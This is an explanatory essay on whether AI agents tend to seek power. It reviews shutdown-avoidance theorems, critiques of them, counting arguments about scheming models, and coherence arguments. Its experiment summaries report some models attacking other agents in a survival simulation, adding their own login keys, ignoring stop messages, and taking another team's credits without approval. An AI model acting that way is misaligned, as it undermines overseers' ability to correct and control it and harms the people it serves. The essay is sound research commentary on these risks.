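Copies matter because they let us pair each reward function that favours B with one that favours A. If a reward function makes B better than A, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes A better than B, because A then offers everything B used to offer, while B offers only what some part of A used to offer. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour B can't outnumber those that favour A.

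### The two main results

One of the two main results of Turner and colleagues holds at every discount rate. If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, most reward functions give the state with more options at least as much power. Similarly, if the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, most reward functions favour the action that keeps more options open, provided the agent can reach the states involved only through those two actions. For example, a robot that could break a vase will tend not to do so straight away, because it can't put the vase back together.

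The copy has to be exact, including its timing, and the two-button example fails this test. An agent that shuts down spends its 9 remaining discounted steps in one state, while an agent that goes to the library spends 0.9 at the junction and 8.1 in the library. No relabelling of the states makes these numbers match. The theorem would apply if shutting down also involved an intermediate step, such as saving files. The file-saving state would then correspond to the junction, and the shutdown state to the library.

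The other main result avoids this problem by considering agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future (γ = 1). The rewards they collect before settling don't affect that average, which depends only on the long-run share of time they spend in each state. If an agent could settle in either of two separate groups of states, and the larger group contains a copy of the smaller, most reward functions favour settling in the larger group.

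Agents like this therefore tend not to settle in any particular state if there are at least two others where they could stay for ever. They may still pass through it, as a robot might cross the middle of a room without staying there. But an agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so most reward functions lead it to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If the player steps left into a ghost, the game ends, while other directions leave thousands of outcomes possible. So most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's scoring system.

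### Agents that are not optimal

No system trained on a hard task finds the best policy every time. The definition of power also overstates the power of real agents. It would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because there is a policy under which you buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant based on the best policies an agent knows. If an agent knows how to reach three of five final states and rewards are uniformly random, its power in this sense is 3/4, compared with 5/6 if it knew how to reach all five.

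*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument doesn't require the agent to be optimal. The result applies to any procedure whose decisions depend on an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if one fixed swap turns every setting where it favours A into a setting where it favours B. This guarantees that the procedure favours B in at least as many settings as it favours A.

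Their stronger theorem applies when n different swaps all work and never produce the same setting twice. The settings that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. In the example with two buttons, shutdown can be swapped with the library, the workshop or the garden, so n is 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6.

Many procedures are retargetable, including some foolish ones. An agent that always picked the outcome it liked least would also avoid shutdown under three quarters of the permutations. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that shuts down whatever its settings, because that agent is not retargetable.

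Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the opening position, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that climbing down the ladder is the only way to survive. If the agent's settings are rewards for individual moves, most settings favour one of the other four moves, and the agent dies. But most settings favour surviving if they are rewards for later states of the game, so the agent climbs down. Both predictions come from the same kind of argument, so one has to know whether the agent's settings reward its moves or their results before using it.

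Suppose the agent cares only about what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the agent can be in more places and have more combinations of points and items. A perfect planner would therefore leave the room under the great majority of reward functions. The ratio of reward functions that make it leave to those that make it stay is at least the number of screens outside divided by the number inside, rounded down.

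Learning algorithms are a harder case. Suppose the reward depends on which keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent is carrying at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. It never finds a sword, so changing the sword's value doesn't affect what it does, and it isn't retargetable in this way. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms does find the sword. According to Turner and Tadepalli, if it stayed in the first room, this would be because it valued the key more, and swapping the two values would make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, should be more retargetable still.

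From this they infer that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. If they are right, the share of reward settings leading to such behaviour should rise as algorithms improve, which can be tested. But their analysis of the game is only semi-formal, and they call part of the argument about real-world agents speculation. They also list cases where the results are not concerning or do not apply: an AI that shares human interests, one that isn't retargetable, and one that is retargetable only over its immediate actions.

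### How much depends on the symmetries

People still cite Turner and colleagues' paper as the main formal result on power-seeking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats power-seeking as proved for optimal policies, but notes that the theorem covers most reward functions, under symmetry assumptions. Turner and colleagues' results apply to optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the whole state, and most real tasks are not like that. Irregular randomness can also break the symmetry between two sets of options. Turner and colleagues say explicitly that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

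The results also depend on how the modeller describes the environment. Suppose the designers of the agent with two buttons add a menu offering three ways to shut down, and the model treats each as a separate final state. There are now three shutdown states and three others. If all their rewards are independent, the predicted chance that a patient agent shuts down rises from 25% to 50%, although nothing important about the machine has changed. Ideally, a macroscopic law would come with a rule for deciding which differences between states to ignore, as the gas law does, but these theorems don't have one.

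### Avoiding shutdown and controlling people

Even where the theorems apply, they may not support the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. That argument needs the premise of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the theorems are about staying switched on, so Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. At most, the theorems help to explain why an AI already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop.

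The formal meaning of "power" widens the gap. An agent gains power in this sense when it becomes better placed to achieve whatever goals it might have, and those goals could be to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. An agent that wants to keep its options open might seem to need all the resources it can get, but Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, replies that getting rid of people could also close options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

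*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds similar gaps in the more general argument from instrumental convergence to shutdown avoidance. One is that agents have several goals. Another is that agents that tend to avoid shutdown across a wide range of situations may not do so in the situations that matter most, where their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

A defender of the theorems could reply that when an agent stops people from using its off switch, they lose a form of control over AI, whatever the agent wants to do next. This seems right, and it is a good reason to care about the theorems. But in the example with two buttons, the agent presses the buttons itself. In the real world, people may be trying to turn it off, and to stop them it would have to deceive them, hide from them or overpower them. A model of this would have to include those actions and their consequences,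 some of which the agent might care about.

The defender could also go back to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose theorems do cover taking resources from the region where people live. The defender must then assume that the agent is indifferent to that region, or values it less than what the agent stands to gain, and that the agent's utility is a sum over regions and depends only on how things end up. Thorstad points out that ethics and decision theory offer many ways to resist harmful trade-offs, such as rules against certain actions, limits on how much utility any gain can bring, and aversion to risk. The theorems don't cover an agent with a strict rule against taking things from people, for example. The defender gets a more relevant conclusion, but only by assuming a good deal about goals that were supposed to be unknown.

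### Dreamland

Thorstad's other main objection is that the theorem can also predict harmless behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can go from any state to any other in one step, and every state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

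Suppose the two-button agent's shutdown button instead leads to a Dreamland with 97 states, while the other button still leads to the library, the workshop or the garden. With independent random rewards, the best of the 100 final states is in Dreamland 97% of the time, so a patient agent will almost certainly go there.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy fix, because designers can give their AI a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent wouldn't be lured in, because one sheep is much like another and the agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it means giving up on counting states. If 97 states can be worth no more than one, then shutdown being a single state doesn't show that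 agents will avoid it.

The defender could argue that the outside world is bigger than any Dreamland. An agent that stays outside can also count sheep, and it can do many other things. The options outside would then contain a copy of Dreamland, and the theorem would favour staying out. This argument works only if the agent could also run outside every process it could run in Dreamland. Otherwise the prediction depends on which of two enormous sets of states is larger, and the size of each depends on how the modeller describes the states.

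A better reply is to count only the differences that could plausibly matter to an agent. If all 97 kinds of sheep-counting are worth the same to the agent, Dreamland is effectively one outcome, and the chance that it is the best of the four returns to 1/4. Turner and Tadepalli's stronger theorem can already handle this, because it allows only swaps that lead to another permissible setting. If every permissible setting gives all kinds of sheep-counting the same reward, no swap can exploit how many kinds there are. Part of their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* similarly uses rewards that depend on four kinds of item rather than on every possible screen.

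But the same grouping has to apply outside Dreamland. If the agent cares only about being left in peace, and the library, the workshop and the garden are equally peaceful, they also count as one outcome and the odds are even. So before counting outcomes, someone has to find out which features of the world the agent's goals depend on, and permuting rewards can't show that for a given agent. Checking that the swaps work is also laborious. Turner and Tadepalli's proofs for a few decisions in one Atari game run to several pages.

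## From most possible goals to the goals that training produces

The power-seeking theorems describe what most reward functions favour, and "most" has no meaning without a measure, a rule that gives each set of possibilities a weight. In a town with 900 cats and 100 dogs, most pets are cats if each animal counts once, but dogs may well be the majority if animals are counted by the kilogram. Turner and colleagues count every permutation of the rewards once. Their result applies to real AI systems only if training produces goals in roughly the proportions this count gives.

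### Why physicists can count molecular arrangements

Statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the gas law from molecules, has the same problem and a good answer. A microstate specifies the position and momentum of every molecule in a gas. Physicists treat all microstates with the same energy as equally likely, which means giving equal weight to equal volumes in the space of positions and momenta.

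Liouville's theorem supports this choice. It says that if every microstate in a region of that space moves according to the laws of motion, the region changes shape but keeps its volume. So if all microstates are equally likely now, they will still be equally likely in an hour. A measure that was uniform over positions and kinetic energies wouldn't generally have this property. The theorem doesn't prove that the physicists' measure is right, because the motion leaves other measures unchanged too. The rest of the support comes from experiments, in which the pressures of thin gases match those calculated with the uniform measure.

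For goals, training would have to take the place of the laws of motion. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts with random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. This process doesn't preserve volume. Networks with very different starting parameters end up behaving alike, much as rain that falls all over a valley ends up in one river. A measure that is uniform at the start of training will be very uneven at the end.

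Training does define its own measure over goals, though, in which each goal's weight is the share of training runs from random starting points that would produce it. This would be the right measure for predicting behaviour, but estimating it would require training a large model thousands of times, which is far too expensive, and identifying the goal each network had learned. Researchers could justify a less expensive measure as physicists justified theirs, by showing that it makes correct predictions, in this case about how often trained agents avoid shutdown.

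Without such support, the answer depends on how the modeller describes the outcomes. In the two-button example, describing shutdown as three states instead of one raised its predicted chance from 25% to 50%. With four or more shutdown states, most goals would favour shutting down.

### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad objects that we can't use permuted rewards to predict how a given agent will behave, because it pursues its own values and not rearranged versions of them. The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values, for example if its designers had trained it slightly differently, but he doubts that it could.

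Thorstad's example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would prefer to rob her, but he doesn't think he came close to having that preference. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, the share of permutations of these values that favour a crime rises from a half to three quarters, even though thinking of more crimes doesn't make anyone more likely to commit one.

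This seems right, and it means that any prediction needs an account of what training does. But it doesn't show that training gives agents good values. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent agent, even with imperfect training data, would learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. However, an agent can learn what people value without caring about it, as con artists do. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only goal were to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which is good evidence that it knows the right answer but weaker evidence about what it would do.

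### The dispute over counting arguments

The argument Thorstad criticizes is a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 essay, gives the general form of such arguments: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. In the essay's example, the Ys are goals compatible with human survival.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute a counting argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith about "schemers", AI systems that only pretend to share their designers' aims. Carlsmith argues that training seems likely to produce a schemer because far more goals would give an AI a reason to pretend than would make it behave well sincerely.

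Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument, using a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong. The counting argument therefore implies that the network should fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

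Other researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks often had parameters close to those of networks that generalized well. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that got 98.5% of new cases right. So training strongly favours some functions over others, and counting functions doesn't account for this.

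Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for the faces of a die because manufacturers make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to the die's orientation, we would expect the die to come to rest at any angle, including balanced on a corner. If we applied it to whether something happens or doesn't, everything would have a 50% chance. Having rejected the principle, Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

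Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected counting argument in the discussion below the essay. The main correction is to count settings of the network's parameters instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones do, so this count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. The parody then fails, but the argument about goals must also change, because simple goals now get more weight.

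One commenter asked what the counting still adds in that case. If a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 60%. The defenders answered that any such argument needs some measure, and that every reasonable one they could think of puts most of the weight on goals that people wouldn't want. This could be true, but nobody in the exchange worked out such a measure. The sceptic also pointed out that the same reasoning seems to rule out image classifiers and helpful chatbots, which do generalise as their designers want.

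A better reply is that a wrong goal can be harder to detect than a wrong sum. A network that has learned the wrong function makes mistakes on the next batch of problems. But an agent that plans far enough ahead could behave well throughout training whatever its goal, because behaving well would keep that goal from being changed. Almost every goal would then fit the training data, and simplicity wouldn't especially favor the one the designers intended. This applies only to agents capable of such planning, and the commenter who made the point wasn't sure it was a good way to think about current language models. Pretending also takes extra computation, which counts somewhat against it.

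Belrose and Pope also object that a goal is a short description of a pattern of behaviour, not a slot in the network that training fills at random. On their view, we can predict an AI's goals by looking at the behaviour in its training data. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As the number of plans grows, they expect the system to pick absurd ones, such as cleaning the theatre for ever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the management. This is plausible for a system that simply filters plans, but less clear for one that gets better at planning because its trainers reward it for results.

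The parody shows that counting every function equally is the wrong measure for trained networks, but not that the right measure favours the goals designers want. An estimate of 0.1% is also very confident for something nobody has measured.

### What Turner says about trained systems

Alex Turner's claims have become more cautious. In 2021, Turner and colleagues expected future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. A year later, Turner and Tadepalli replaced the theory's assumption of optimality with retargetability. That year, Turner also argued that an agent may never learn to pursue its training reward. By 2024, he had rejected the best-known counting arguments about scheming.

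Retargetability doesn't solve the measure problem either, because designers don't choose the settings of a training procedure at random.

Some critics go further and say that results about optimal policies are useless, because no physical machine could compute the optimal policy for anything like the real world. The usual reply is that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to notice that it will achieve less after a shutdown. That is fair if the agent has a goal that shutdown would frustrate, but the dispute is about whether training produces such goals.

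### Counting only the goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the theorems to account for training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour is optimal in the states it visited during training.

One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end, so the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

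Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a situation it has never encountered, where it can either shut down or continue. They assume that the shutdown state and all the states the agent can reach from this situation are also new to it. The rewards for these states had no effect on training, so swapping them produces another training-compatible goal.

If the agent shuts down, it collects the reward for shutdown, r(off), once. If it carries on, it can keep returning to some place x and collect r(x) each time. Let V be the number of visits to x, with later visits discounted. V is greater than 1 if the agent is patient enough. Leaving ties aside, the proof has two steps:

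1. If shutting down is optimal, then r(off) is at least V × r(x), so r(off) is greater than r(x).
2. After swapping the two rewards, carrying on is worth at least V × r(off), while shutting down is worth only r(x). So the agent carries on.

If there are n such places, swapping the shutdown state's reward with each of theirs gives n different goals. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore make the agent avoid shutdown, or at least 90% when there are nine places. The agent's patience determines which places count. With a discount factor of 0.9, a place where the agent can stay for good counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps.

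This is a real improvement, because it predicts behaviour in new situations from a set of goals that training has already narrowed down. But Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that they haven't shown to hold, and some of them are demanding:

- The agent learns a goal, in the form of a reward function.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely.
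- Rewards are never negative. An agent that expected only bad things from carrying on would rather stop.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knows from training. An office assistant facing an unusual request usually can.

The theorem also requires a finite environment and a patient agent. Because the shutdown state has to be new, the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose training included shutdowns.

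The weakest assumption is that the goal is chosen at random. This gives equal weight to every way of assigning rewards to unseen states, just as the parody gives equal weight to every way of answering unseen sums. In CoinRun, when the coin moved, the agent ran to the end of the level as it always had, rather than doing something arbitrary. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem.

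Thorstad makes a similar point about an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, in levels with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer and milder as training gets broader, since any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. He may be right, but training can produce a goal that is simple and still wrong, as it did with running to the end of the level. A preference for simple goals makes an agent's behaviour less arbitrary, but we can't predict from it whether the agent will accept being switched off.

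### Asking language models what they would do

Researchers can also skip the counting and look for convergent goals in trained models. A positive result supports the theory only if the model seeks survival or resources because they help with its goal, not because the prompt suggests it or because characters in human writing behave that way.

In 2025 He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval to test whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 scenarios in six categories, including shutdown avoidance, hacking and self-replication, and another language model judges the answers. Some scenarios come close to asking for the behaviour. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks for its planned actions, including any that people might not notice.

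Alparslan and colleagues ran these scenarios on 16 successive versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think. The rate of such answers rose early in reinforcement learning, then fell well below its starting point. They found that harmful wording in the prompts didn't explain the pattern. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate also dropped, from 36% at the start to 22% at the end.

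The judging is a bigger problem. GPT-4o produced the main scores, and Gemini 2.0 Flash served as a check. GPT-4o found no instrumental behaviour in 75% of the answers at the start of the sequence and 88% at the end. The two judges agreed on exactly those percentages of answers, and the average gap between their scores equalled GPT-4o's average score at both points. We would see both results if Gemini had flagged nothing. Gemini's scores may therefore show no decline because it found no instrumental behaviour even at the start.

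Even if the decline is real, it is hard to say whether it counts against the theory. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, where acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown brings no benefit. The theorems don't imply that reinforcement learning in general produces power-seeking, though the result should surprise anyone who expects it to.

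A short passage in the prompt can greatly change how often a model gives instrumental answers. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two passages to the end of each InstrumentalEval scenario. One told the model to put its objective first and preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters gave instrumental answers 82% of the time with the first passage and 3% with the second. Part of the drop came from refusals, which rose from 13% to 20%.

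The gap was much smaller, 60% against 25%, in the base version of the same model, which has had no training in following instructions. This suggests that the large gap mostly reflects instruction-following. A believer in instrumental convergence could argue that the passage changes the model's final goal, and that a model whose goal is to follow instructions has no reason to resist. If so, the benchmark mainly measures the behavior requested in the prompt. Hoscilowicz compared only the two passages, so the results don't show what the models do without either passage.

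### Survival in a simulated world

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests eight language models in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation of creatures that compete for food on a grid. Moving uses energy, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but doesn't tell the agents to survive.

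In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%. The Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed the same. The percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one.

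Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, which faded when death was only part of a game. But GPT-4o could equally be continuing a survival story in one way and a game in another. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to the models' training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. This explanation competes with instrumental convergence, since the prompt gave the agents no final goal that survival could serve.

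Another of their experiments did give agents a goal, which was to fetch treasure from the north. In one version, the only way there led through lethal poison. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead. An agent that wanted only the treasure would gain nothing by turning back, because it would then certainly fail to get it. The models that always went ahead therefore behaved more as the theory predicts than those that often turned back.

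### Realistic work with a tempting shortcut

In more recent tests, researchers give models ordinary work and watch what they do. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) made seven models the administrators of a Linux computer. The models completed 2,800 tasks, such as configuring a server, in runs of ten. An AI judge looked for actions that went beyond the task to gain access, resources or permanence, for example adding the model's own login key while setting up remote access. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

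Even the highest figure may be too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished its task and started the next one in the queue without instructions, guessing what to do from the title, which looks more like confusion than an attempt to gain power. But the judge may have missed subtle cases. It caught every run in which the researchers had explicitly told a model to seek power, but those runs are easier to detect.

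In some runs, Azarm and colleagues warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The flagged rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it, although we might expect the threat to increase power-seeking if the models valued survival as a means to their goals. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to repair tasks it had failed and saying openly that it wanted to get above 70%. This is consistent with the theory, because doing the work well was the easiest way to survive. Some models also refused to obey messages telling them to stop, mostly because they doubted that the messages were genuine.

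*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run short of money. The model can cut costs and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. Software checked what the models had done, so the main results don't depend on an AI judge's interpretation of what they wrote.

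The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also changed one feature of the tasks at a time, with 210 attempts per version:

| Change | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|
| Block the official route | 4 | 37 |
| Permit the shortcut | 4 | 17 |
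| Make the rules vague | 4 | 14 |
| Say that success is critical | 4 | 4 |
| Keep the shortcut permitted, but make it useless | 17 | 1 |

The last row is the best evidence for the theory in any of these experiments. The models had permission in both versions and almost stopped using the shortcut when it no longer helped, so they weren't just imitating villains from fiction. The first row also fits the theory, because models broke the rules far more often when nothing else would work. In most of the cases the researchers could confirm from the records, the model had tried the official route first. Even with that route blocked, the models didn't use the shortcut in 173 of 210 attempts. Prompts also mattered here. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 attempts to 4.

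Raising the stakes had no visible effect, which counts somewhat against the idea that these models weigh the value of success against the downside of breaking a rule. Perhaps calling a task critical in the prompt has little influence on them, or perhaps the effect was too small to detect against a baseline of four cases.

This evidence shows that models sometimes choose means that suit their ends, but instrumental convergence also requires agents with very different ends to choose the same means. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their results don't establish this. One could test it by giving the same model many unrelated goals in the same environment and counting how many lead it to seize resources or resist shutdown. Their seven tasks are a small step in that direction, and the behaviour varied widely among them, with three tasks producing 73 of the 86 shortcuts.

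## Coherence arguments: whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

Most of the theorems so far assume that the agent maximises something. Tarsney's random agents maximise expected utility, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a reward function to pursue. Coherence arguments are meant to justify this assumption by showing that any sufficiently capable agent will be coherent, whatever it wants. An agent is coherent if its choices are consistent with maximising the expected value of some utility function.

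The usual version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agent's choices don't fit the maximisation of any expected utility, some series of offers can lead it into a dominated choice. Such a choice leaves the agent worse off in some way it cares about, and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently capable agents don't make dominated choices.
3. So sufficiently capable agents choose as expected-utility maximisers would.

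People who use the argument often go on to conclude that such agents will have goals, gather resources and resist shutdown. If the argument worked, anyone could use it to bound an agent's behaviour knowing only that the agent is capable.

### Paying to go round in circles

Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a reference article that defends the argument, borrows an example from Omohundro. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will spend a lot of money on taxis, travelling in a circle between the three cities.

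Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. Starting with A, it pays $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It now has A again but is $3 poorer, so it would have done better to refuse every offer. Decision theorists call a series of offers that exploits preferences like these a money pump.

This pump works only on agents that don't look ahead. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and refusing one ends the trading. It can work out that swapping C for B would lead it to buy back A, which it likes less than C. So it stops after the first swap, having paid 1 for C, which it prefers to keeping A. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that also work on agents that look ahead, and the serious versions of the argument rely on those.

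### What the famous theorem proves

The theorem that people cite most often in this debate is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
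- Independence: if the agent prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, as long as the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between them. No outcome is so bad that the agent would stick with B however small the risk of that outcome became.

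An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can calculate these utilities from the agent's preferences. For example, the driver on the way to the airport was indifferent between the two routes when the chance of a jam was 10%. If arriving early has a utility of 10 for him and missing the flight has a utility of 0, arriving just in time must have a utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

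The theorem lets us describe an agent much more briefly. Three outcomes can form infinitely many lotteries, but if the axioms hold, three numbers are enough to work out the agent's preference between any two lotteries.

But it doesn't prove that any agent obeys the axioms, and it has nothing to do with dominated choices. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems that people cite for premise 1 and found that none of them establishes it. The Dutch book theorems show that an agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its beliefs break the laws of probability, but they constrain its beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem rules out dominated policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

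Premise 1 therefore depends on finding a money pump for each axiom. Nobody has found one for continuity. The closest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to remove a risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or one in a trillion. This may be foolish, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so the trade isn't a guaranteed loss.

Completeness matters most because the arguments for the other three axioms depend on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has given the most extensive set of money-pump arguments, argues for completeness first and then uses it to argue for the others.

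### Options that an agent can't compare

An agent that faces two options has to do something, but it can violate completeness by lacking a preference between them without being indifferent. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still can't choose, you have a gap in your preferences. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory.

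*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, because the people who supply it usually have to pick one of two answers even when they find them incomparable. This makes gaps in their preferences easy to miss.

The money pump for completeness uses such a gap. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but can't compare B with either. If it starts with A, its preferences allow it to swap A for B, and then B for A-minus. If it makes both swaps, it has lost a dollar for nothing.

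But its preferences don't make it accept these swaps either, whereas the agent with circular preferences wanted each one. Thornley suggests that the agent could follow the rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the agent refuses A-minus and keeps B. Thornley shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Petersen (2023) developed this into a general rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

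If Thornley is right, an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising the expected utility of what it ends up with. Such an agent is harder to predict, because an observer needs to know its history as well as its options. It will refuse to swap the album for the egg if it once had both the egg and the dollar, but it may accept if it found the album in the attic.

### Replies in defence of completeness

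One reply is that real agents rarely know what offers are coming. Thornley answers that we can then blame any loss on the agent's ignorance instead of its preferences. This defends the agent's rationality well, but the coherence argument is supposed to predict what capable AI systems will be like. Training might favour complete preferences if agents that have them lose less from not knowing future offers.

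The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell reply differently in *Why Not Subagents*. Wentworth once argued that there was nothing wrong with an agent that always keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, rather than trade it for the other. But he and Lorell now argue that such an agent can commit itself to more complete preferences and do strictly better, even by its original preferences.

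For example, the agent could be like a committee of two members who can each veto any trade. A coin toss decides which of two offers the committee gets. One offer gives the first member 3 and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. If the members wait for the toss before deciding, the member who would lose will veto the offer and both will get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

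The committee that waits has lost nothing to a money pump, but it has missed a gain that both members wanted. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes weak efficiency, which is immunity to money pumps, from strong efficiency, which is taking every certain gain. The case for completeness depends on strong efficiency, but one speaker in the dialogue thinks that real groups of agents usually have only the weak kind.

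A defender of incomplete preferences can answer that the agent only has to compare whole plans before the toss, since both members already prefer the plan of accepting. This seems right, but if the agent can randomise, an observer could still describe its plan afterwards as expected-utility maximisation, because any plan that can't be improved for one member without hurting the other maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. However, the agent's preferences don't determine whether the weights are 50 to 50 or 90 to 10, so the observer couldn't have used this description to predict which plan the agent would pick.

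### Whether AI will avoid exploitation

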